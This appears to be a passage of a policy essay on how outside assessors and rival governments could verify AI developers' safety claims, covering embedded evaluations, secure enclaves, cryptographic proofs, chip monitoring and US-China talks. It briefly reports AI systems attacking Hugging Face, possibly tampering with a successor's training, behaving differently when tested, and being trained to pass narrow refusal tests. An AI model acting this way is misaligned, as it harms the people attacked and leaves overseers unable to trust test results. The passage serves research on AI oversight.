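OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may also be true, but an assessor can have deep access to one training run and still know nothing about the company's other work.

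In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded assessment.

OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He was also disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo and said the access was too limited to assess the claims OpenAI had announced.

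Starting small is defensible. In July Apollo had itself suggested a trial in which the developer would share only the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints, but its purpose was to develop methods before asking for more. One of the four claims in the pilot is that models have never worked against the company during internal use, and assessors cannot establish that by examining one part of one model's training. If OpenAI wants to grant access in stages, it could limit the first report to claims that the first stage can test.

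The dispute also shows why an assessor should insist on the right to describe the limits on its access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, the public knew that Apollo considered its access too narrow. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between leaving the pilot and publishing a report that looked more thorough than it was.

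### Can an invited assessor be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

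The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR relies on Anthropic's continued consent. If METR published something that seriously embarrassed the company, Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement, and it might prefer the resulting bad publicity to another damaging report.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It said that Anthropic's February analysis did not support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. METR's November finding about the company's early warning threshold was also unflattering. But these reports don't show what METR would do if a finding threatened the whole relationship. An assessor could be frank about a survey and still hesitate to call for a halt.

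Completely separating assessors from the companies would be difficult because few people without industry experience understand these systems well enough to assess them. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, removes one form of dependence, but Transluce still needs access that only OpenAI can give. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire may have shown its independence by giving up more money than Transluce did.

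### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was partly about their dealings with outside groups. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable.

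In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs. According to their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They say Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also deny leaking information about new model designs to the press.

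Wang's case seems to have been different. The letter says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

This is the researchers' own account, and an outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. Even if it did, the dismissals could make embedded assessment less effective. The letter says that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. An employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a faulty monitor would probably remember what happened to METR's last contact, even if the employee was on the company's approved list.

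The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to end its work with METR or to restrict outside assessors. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November but did restrict outside assessors, which it may have planned to do anyway.

An agreement therefore has to cover the host's staff as well as the visitors. Employees need to know in advance what they may discuss, with whom, and whether they could be fired for an honest mistake. This would be more urgent with a foreign visitor, because in some countries an employee who disclosed too much could face a criminal charge.

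### British officials and American models

The closest thing to a foreign government inspecting American AI is the testing of advanced models by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The companies took part voluntarily, so the institute depended on their cooperation, as METR does.

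The institute's experience shows that an American company will let foreign officials study an unreleased model. But those officials came from a close ally, and testing a model reveals much less than being inside the company that made it. The institute could find out how a model would respond to a request for help with a cyberattack, for example, without seeing the training data or learning how carefully the staff guarded the weights.

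*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and even the US government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access to test models rigorously. A foreign government not on friendly terms with the United States could expect less access.

The British institute, UK AISI, describes an approach that would test models at several points during development and use instead of only once before release. Testers would return when a model exceeded the previous best results in training or use, when the developer added an important feature such as web search, or when outside research made existing models more capable.

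A foreign tester could detect two of these events without help, because new features are visible to customers and outside research is often public. But only the developer knows when a model in training has beaten the previous record. The British would have to learn that from the company or from someone stationed inside it.

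## Checking claims about an AI system without revealing it

A government that can't station anyone inside a foreign AI company could still ask the company for evidence that a model passed the agreed safety test before it was used. A visitor would need to confirm that the company tested the same model it put to use, that the model met the agreed standard, and that the test came first. The company wants to keep its weights and training methods secret. The visitor may also need to keep the test questions secret, because a company that has seen them can train its next model to answer them.

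There are three main ways to produce such evidence. A sealed computer can run the visitor's test on the host's model, the host can prove mathematically that it ran a stated computation, or inspectors can check records of what the host's chips did.

### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company running the machine can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software. The host and the visitor check the signed fingerprint before they send anything. Then the host sends the model's weights, the visitor sends the test, and the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

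In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with a company's real secret model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, brought safety prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

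Each side also had secret code that the other had to approve before it ran. The design lets the owner black out parts of a program if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. For example, a hidden line may multiply two matrices but may not open a network connection.

The trial fell short of this design. Gemini relied on Google's own software components, which would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect everything. Google's services also signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. AVERI's prompts were probably safe, since Google had little reason to steal them, but a government with classified test questions would want to use another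 company's cloud.

*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports that the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff saw the responses and judged them. This is harmless for a model already on sale, but an unreleased model's responses could reveal what the host wants to hide. The enclave would then have to score the responses itself and release only a pass or fail, like the lights on a warhead detector. The host would need to inspect the scoring program first.

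The enclave also can't confirm that the weights it receives belong to the model the company uses. A dishonest host could submit a safer model instead. To prevent this, the enclave could release a fingerprint of the weights along with the result, and the host could later show the same fingerprint wherever the model runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the code and weights in the enclave match those in deployment or training. This would take far more work than a single test, because the visitor would need trustworthy evidence from the machines that serve the model.

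The enclave slows the chip by less than 5 percent, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports timings from an earlier trial, run in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute. In place of secret material, the trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public biology questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent moving the files and computing.

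So sealed testing already works for a model that fits on one chip, between parties that broadly trust each other. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind. The largest models need many linked chips, and nobody has yet tried to seal a group of linked chips for such a test. A hostile government would also be much harder to guard against than Google. If it extracted a chip's secret numbers, it could forge the signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand such an attacker.

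### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had run the Nuclear Cities Initiative, used much simpler methods to handle secrets on both sides. In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

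After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a filter to spot dangerous nuclear questions in Claude's ordinary traffic. The NNSA could not tell Anthropic everything that makes a question dangerous, because some of it is classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic built the filter from it.

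To test the filter, Anthropic invented more than 300 conversations based on examples from the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. The two then improved the filter and repeated the process.

Anthropic reports that the filter caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the conversations correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test conversations were dangerous, so a test of 300 conversations would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 9 percent chance of flagging none of those 80. In real traffic, where nearly every conversation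 is harmless, it would produce about 30,000 false alarms per million conversations.

Real traffic did prove harder for the filter, which flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second step cleared them by summarising several flagged conversations together. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who had not known it was running.

The NNSA never had to see a user's conversation, and Anthropic never had to see the classified material. But the NNSA relied on Anthropic to run the filter and report the scores honestly. This was reasonable because both wanted the filter to work, whereas a rival government would want to run the test itself. The filter may also miss warning signs that were too sensitive to include in the list shared with Anthropic.

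### Proofs that need no trusted chip

The host can run a computation on its own machines and produce a cryptographic proof, a file that the visitor can check with ordinary software. The visitor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the host has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes the check if the result is false. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights hidden.

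*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that comes close to proving that a model passed a test. The visitor sets the scoring rule and the range of passing scores. The host then sends a commitment, a string that ties the host to one set of weights without revealing them. The visitor chooses the test questions only after receiving the commitment, so the host can't adjust the model to suit them. The host then runs the model on the questions and proves the model's score.

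Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations inside the model rather than one complete proof. The visitor learns the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. The host learns the visitor's questions, so the visitor needs new questions for the next model.

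The test also covered only 512 tokens, a few hundred words. A serious test of dangerous capabilities may let a model work for hours with software tools. If proving time grew in proportion to length, a million tokens would take about three days for the 13-billion-parameter model, and leading models now have more than a trillion parameters.

Like most such systems, this one proves a result about a simplified copy of the model that uses whole numbers. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the copy and the real model can diverge over a long answer. Song's system checks the arithmetic the real model performs, but only at randomly chosen points. Ten checks will catch an error 99.9 percent of the time if half of the computation is wrong, but less than 10 percent of the time if 1 percent is wrong.

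Song's default settings would accept a response even if just under half of its tokens broke the rules. That is enough to catch companies that secretly give customers a cheaper model, which is Song's purpose, because a swap makes nearly all of the computation wrong. But cheating on a safety test might require changing only a few words, to turn the start of a dangerous answer into a refusal. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with a tolerance of half and a looser security target, one proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

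Other researchers have reduced the cost by giving up something else:

- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run on a 70-billion-parameter model that proved 5 of its 163 parts in 1,259 seconds. Three of the five were random, so they would miss a single altered part about 98 percent of the time. The slow whole-number computation before the proof probably took more than half a day, for a text of at most eight tokens.
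- *Sable* (2026) proves the exact output of a model in minutes, but its developers have not yet built the mode that hides the weights.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that takes 12 milliseconds to check, compared with 2.36 seconds for an earlier full proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. It achieves this partly by showing the visitor some of the weights.

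Even an ordinary processor can prove a small model's output without revealing its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. But in 2026 nobody can do the same for a leading model's full score on a long safety test at a practical cost.

### Records of what the chips did

A visitor who chose the test questions on 1 March knows that the host ran the test after that date. But the host's engineers might have been using the model since January, and neither an enclave nor a proof would reveal this. To detect this earlier use, the visitor needs records of how the host used its chips.

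Data centres already log which customer or team had which chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking these logs against billing records to work out how much computing each customer used. The formula multiplies a chip's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 10^25 operations when they run at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days.

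Inspectors can also ask the host to account for all of its chip time, then rerun some of the listed jobs to check that they match. The aim is to leave too little unexplained time for a violation. In this example, the host has 7.2 million chip-hours to explain. If it accounts for 7.1 million, the missing 100,000 are far too few to hide a month-long training run on all 10,000 chips. But 100,000 chip-hours could run almost 140 chips all month, which might be enough for a team of engineers to use an untested model. This method is therefore better at detecting large training runs than early use.

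The host might also edit its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to fingerprint all traffic. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. They could later pick some at random and have the host send the original messages to a secure facility for checking. The host could not substitute different messages without changing the fingerprints. With 3,200 random checks, the inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 percent of the records were false, but only about a 0.3 percent chance if one in a million were false.

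No one has built the device, though the researchers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would monitor only the outside cables. A company that used an untested model to work on its successor inside the same data centre might send very little over those cables, so the device could miss one of the uses that most worry outside assessors.

Another option is to measure the current that the chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, then raised an alarm when the current differed from them. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

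The method depends on honest reference recordings. When Kimpson included 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips while making the recordings. The test model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test whether measurements of the current could distinguish one model from another. A company that used a model too early would be hiding ordinary use among other ordinary use, and the probe's readings may be the same for both.

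| | Sealed computer | Cryptographic proof | Records of chip use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor must trust | The chip maker and the cloud company | The cryptography | That the logs, taps or sensors miss nothing |
| Host reveals | The agreed result | The result and, in the closest design, the architecture | How much its chips worked, and when |
| Same model as the one in use? | Only if the fingerprints match | Only if the fingerprints match | Only if the records include fingerprints |
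| Met the standard? | Yes | Yes, for small models and short tests | No |
| Tested before use? | No | No | Partly |
| State in 2026 | Tried on a real secret model | Research prototypes | Logs exist, taps are a design, the power probe has worked on one chip |

### Access instead of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, says that inspectors can sometimes do the job of equipment that doesn't exist yet. For example, a government might want to know where another country's AI chips are. Future chips could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where each chip was. But inspectors could start now by visiting the data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

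The same approach could work for a safety test. Two rivals that distrusted secure enclaves could buy an ordinary computer together, keep it off any network, guard it jointly while it ran the test, and destroy its drives afterwards. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a much larger version, in which the parties would build and guard a neutral data centre together. Neither side could read the other's data there, and commitments would show that the models and records brought in were the same ones the host used at home.

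Inspectors' visits are a good substitute for a missing verification device when the task is to count or guard something. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. But inspectors inside a building see more than a device that shows only "pass" or "fail" would reveal, and the host can refuse them entry, as Russia did under the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. If they don't, relying on visits only replaces the technical problem of building the device with the political problem of getting inspectors admitted.

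Two other surveys, both from July 2025, reached similar conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and others, divides the problem into checking what a country declares and checking that it has left nothing out. It describes six largely separate sources of evidence: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Any one of them could in principle be enough. Those that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A state could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

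Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips could be ready much sooner than new security features inside them, perhaps within months. New chips take years to produce, and nobody can completely check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI weapons.

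These three reports share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher also worked on the Harack report, and Miles Brundage worked on both of the 2025 reports and on the Google trial. Two later trials give the reports some support. Within 16 months, researchers had sealed a real company's model and caught hidden training with a power probe. But both trials were small, and neither tested the methods against a government trying to cheat.

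### Is there anything to measure?

Arms inspectors could measure radiation, but AI inspectors have no obvious equivalent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which looked from the outside like the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could check such a reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can partly trace how a model works inside, but not well enough to convince experts everywhere.

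One reply is that AI depends on physical equipment that inspectors can count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive data centres. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Kimpson's probe also supports this reply, since electric current is a physical signal, as neutrons are.

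This approach works well for rules about how much computing a country does, but not for rules about safety. The neutron reading was enough to check compliance because the treaty banned a particular missile with a recognisable pattern. Nobody knows of a pattern in chip use that all dangerous models share. The amount of computing is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same chips.

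The objection also overstates what nuclear inspection could do, since the detectors could not prove that plutonium came from a warhead. A test score is also a measurement, and two governments could agree on how to take it. The important difference from plutonium is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Hidden models and weak tests

All of these methods start with a model or data centre that the host has declared, so a company could test one model properly and never disclose another. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because so few companies make the chips. But developers are learning to spread training across many small sites, so inspectors might have to track even modest numbers of chips. They would depend on whistleblowers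 and spies to find anything that tracking missed.

These methods also cannot show that the two sides agreed on a good test. Suppose the test is 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model passes if it refuses all of them. The host could train the model to refuse requests worded like these, and it might still help a user who worded them differently. An enclave would correctly report that the model passed, and a cryptographic proof would confirm it.

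Secrecy can make a weak test harder to notice. If the questions are secret, outside scientists can't judge them, and the host can't be sure that the test measures what the visitor says it does. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to check private tests for this, but accept that such checks may never be perfect. A fixed test in a sealed computer also prevents follow-up questions, because a visitor who receives only the word "pass" never sees any strange answers that an assessor could have asked about.

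## What the United States and China could let each other see

A team of inspectors or a sealed computer is useful only if the host's government will let it in. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States or China. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and American officials said they also expected to compare ways of testing new models. Neither government appears to have offered the other a visit to an AI site.

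### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical knowledge of the most advanced models or authority over them.

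Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their next summit, in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI. Neither announcement mentions visits or checking what the other side reports.

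The arrangements were still vague two months later. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In October a reporter had asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet. The spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge, without naming it, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

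American officials gave mixed signals too. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

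Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong's account, from the Chinese state news agency, includes only a general remark by Xi that AI should stay under human control. Such an agreement would also be very hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is still involved in the decision.

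Both governments had announced another exchange on AI for November. They may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange, since neither seems to have reported a separate one.

### Who could let a visitor in?

Under the Nuclear Cities Initiative, Minatom ran the closed sites and the US Department of Energy owned the laboratories that sent most of the visitors, so two ministers could settle many matters themselves. AI sites, however, mostly belong to private companies. The American government could promise to let Chinese specialists into Anthropic, but it would have to persuade or compel the company to admit them. Pfizer, for example, agreed to let Russian visitors in only after the vice-president intervened.

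The Asia Society identifies another problem, the "expertise-authority gap". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows more than any other American agency about testing advanced models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. In China, several ministries and a network of technical institutes have an interest in the subject, but none has a clear mandate to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

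Neither government has an obvious team to send or an obvious official to receive one. But a government that really wanted visits could create a team within months, so this is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy.

### Export law, secrecy law and travel

The US Export Administration Regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. They cover conversations and visual inspection as well as files. If a Chinese visitor to an American developer read controlled source code on an engineer's screen, the developer would have exported the code to China and would have needed a licence beforehand.

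American companies can and do get such licences for foreign employees, and the rules exempt published information. But officials have to decide in advance what a visitor may learn, and an inspector's most useful questions are often about something unexpected.

It is also not always clear which AI technology the rules control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Four months later the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. Yet the Asia Society reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because foreign adversaries might get round the model's safeguards. Officials with that concern would presumably worry much more about foreigners visiting the company that built the model.

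The Entity List, the American trade blacklist, could complicate American visits to Chinese AI developers. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large models, to the list in January 2025. An American visiting Zhipu might need a licence to explain an unpublished testing method to its staff.

Chinese law creates similar difficulties. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires people who handle secrets to get official approval before leaving the country, and organisations to follow an official procedure before giving secrets to foreigners. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement body without permission. In 2023 China widened its legal definition of espionage to include obtaining documents and data that bear on national security and interests. These terms are so broad that a Chinese engineer could not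 easily tell whether it was legal to answer an American's question about their company's chips.

Both countries also restrict travel and contact. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. A US law passed in December 2024 generally bars Chinese and Russian citizens from the non-public areas of US nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver, so a Russian scientist would now need a waiver to reciprocate Hecker's 1992 visit.

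Most of these rules let officials make exceptions, so they would probably delay a visit that both governments wanted rather than prevent it. They matter more when one government is half-hearted, because they give any reluctant official a respectable reason to refuse.

### The case for keeping foreigners out

The American case for refusing all foreign access starts from the fact that visitors can't be made to forget what they see. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that many safety methods can also make AI more capable. Developers could train a model to carry out cyberattacks using a test designed to detect that ability. Research into how models work inside, done partly to show that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually,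 but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

American officials also have reason to expect that China would use a visit for spying. The Asia Society mentions Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, the theft of intellectual property and "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Spying allegations involving the former head of Nvidia, the American chip designer, were in the news when Trump went to Shenzhen, although Bessent said the leaders had not discussed them. Bessent thinks that staying ahead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, a visit that narrowed the lead would make the United States less safe even if it made Chinese AI somewhat safer.

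China has at least as good a case for being wary. An American visitor to a Chinese data centre could count the chips and see who made them, which would help the Commerce Department judge how well its export controls were working and which smuggling routes to close. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the department had tightened those controls again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A Chinese security officer could reasonably suspect that an American safety inspector was also there to count chips. Some Chinese commentators already distrusted the talks. Asia Times reported their view that Washington had asked for them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

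The benefits are uncertain, and they would have to outweigh these risks. The exchange of visits to biological sites in the 1990s left both sides at least as suspicious as before. Americans can also study many Chinese models without visiting Chinese sites, because Chinese developers often publish the weights.

This is a strong argument against letting a rival's engineers walk around a laboratory, but a much weaker one against any exchange at all, because not everything at an AI company is equally secret. Refusing all exchange is also risky, because a government that knows nothing about the other's precautions may assume there are none and feel pressure to cut its own.

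### Improving safety in parallel

That last point comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* by Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that each country should instead make its own systems safer in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two governments would still meet to warn each other about new threats, share some methods for detecting dangerous abilities, and explain what each was doing.

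Sheehan's rule is that a shared technique should improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either effect well, and people often misjudge them beforehand. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

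Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word for anything. If Chinese officials say they are testing for some risk, the Americans can't assume they are, but Sheehan thinks a long conversation often makes it "abundantly clear" whether the Chinese have thought seriously about the risk. Any resulting confidence would be in the other side's understanding of the risk, not its intentions.

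That would be useful, especially if American officials now think their Chinese counterparts have never considered the problem. But it would be little evidence of how people behave. The Soviet scientists who misled American and British visitors in 1991 understood plague very well. Similarly, a developer's staff could explain very well why models need testing before use and still skip the test when they were in a hurry.

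RAND is more cautious than Sheehan about technical exchange. It thinks it is safer to discuss how governments and companies manage risk, where to set "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and how to report incidents. The United States might learn more than it revealed, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting.

The incident channel agreed in September is close to what RAND recommended. It is likely to work best for incidents that the other side would notice anyway. When OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, the victim could complain. If a model tampered with its successor's training inside a company, the company might be the only one to know, and its government could report the incident only if the company told it. The other government could not check that it had heard about every incident.

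RAND also values the contact for its own sake, and there is a good precedent for this. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. RAND says that earlier contact between specialists helped make this possible, and that a lack of contact later hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. Later cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories also grew out of earlier contacts. But the locks were unusually easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues point out that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Explaining how to test whether a model can design a pathogen would reveal much more.

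### Research that gives little away

Bucknall and colleagues examine more closely what rivals would give away in different kinds of safety research. Joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national security information or allow sabotage. They compare four areas of research and conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

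Verification is a good candidate because both sides have to understand a checking device before either will trust it. American and Russian scientists worked on their plutonium detector together for the same reason. A better seal or power meter also would not make a model more capable.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, take up this idea in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They look at how the two countries could turn general goals into specific, checkable claims, and describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They also discuss how to do the research so that both countries trust the results.

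The paper is encouraging evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on what the problem is. It is weaker evidence that their governments will act, and Shih and colleagues say that any practical arrangement would need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. It is not fully independent support for the earlier paper, because Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

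### Shared test methods

The two countries could start by agreeing on how to run a test, without exchanging the questions or the results. Seemingly minor details can change the outcome. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once has a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail, while one who lets it try 50 times has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Two honest laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A shared protocol could fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether testers must first undo its training to refuse.

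If the two governments published the protocol, it would no longer count as controlled technology under American export rules. Each side could still keep its questions secret. A Chinese developer might learn from the protocol how to get better performance out of its own models, but much of this knowledge is already public.

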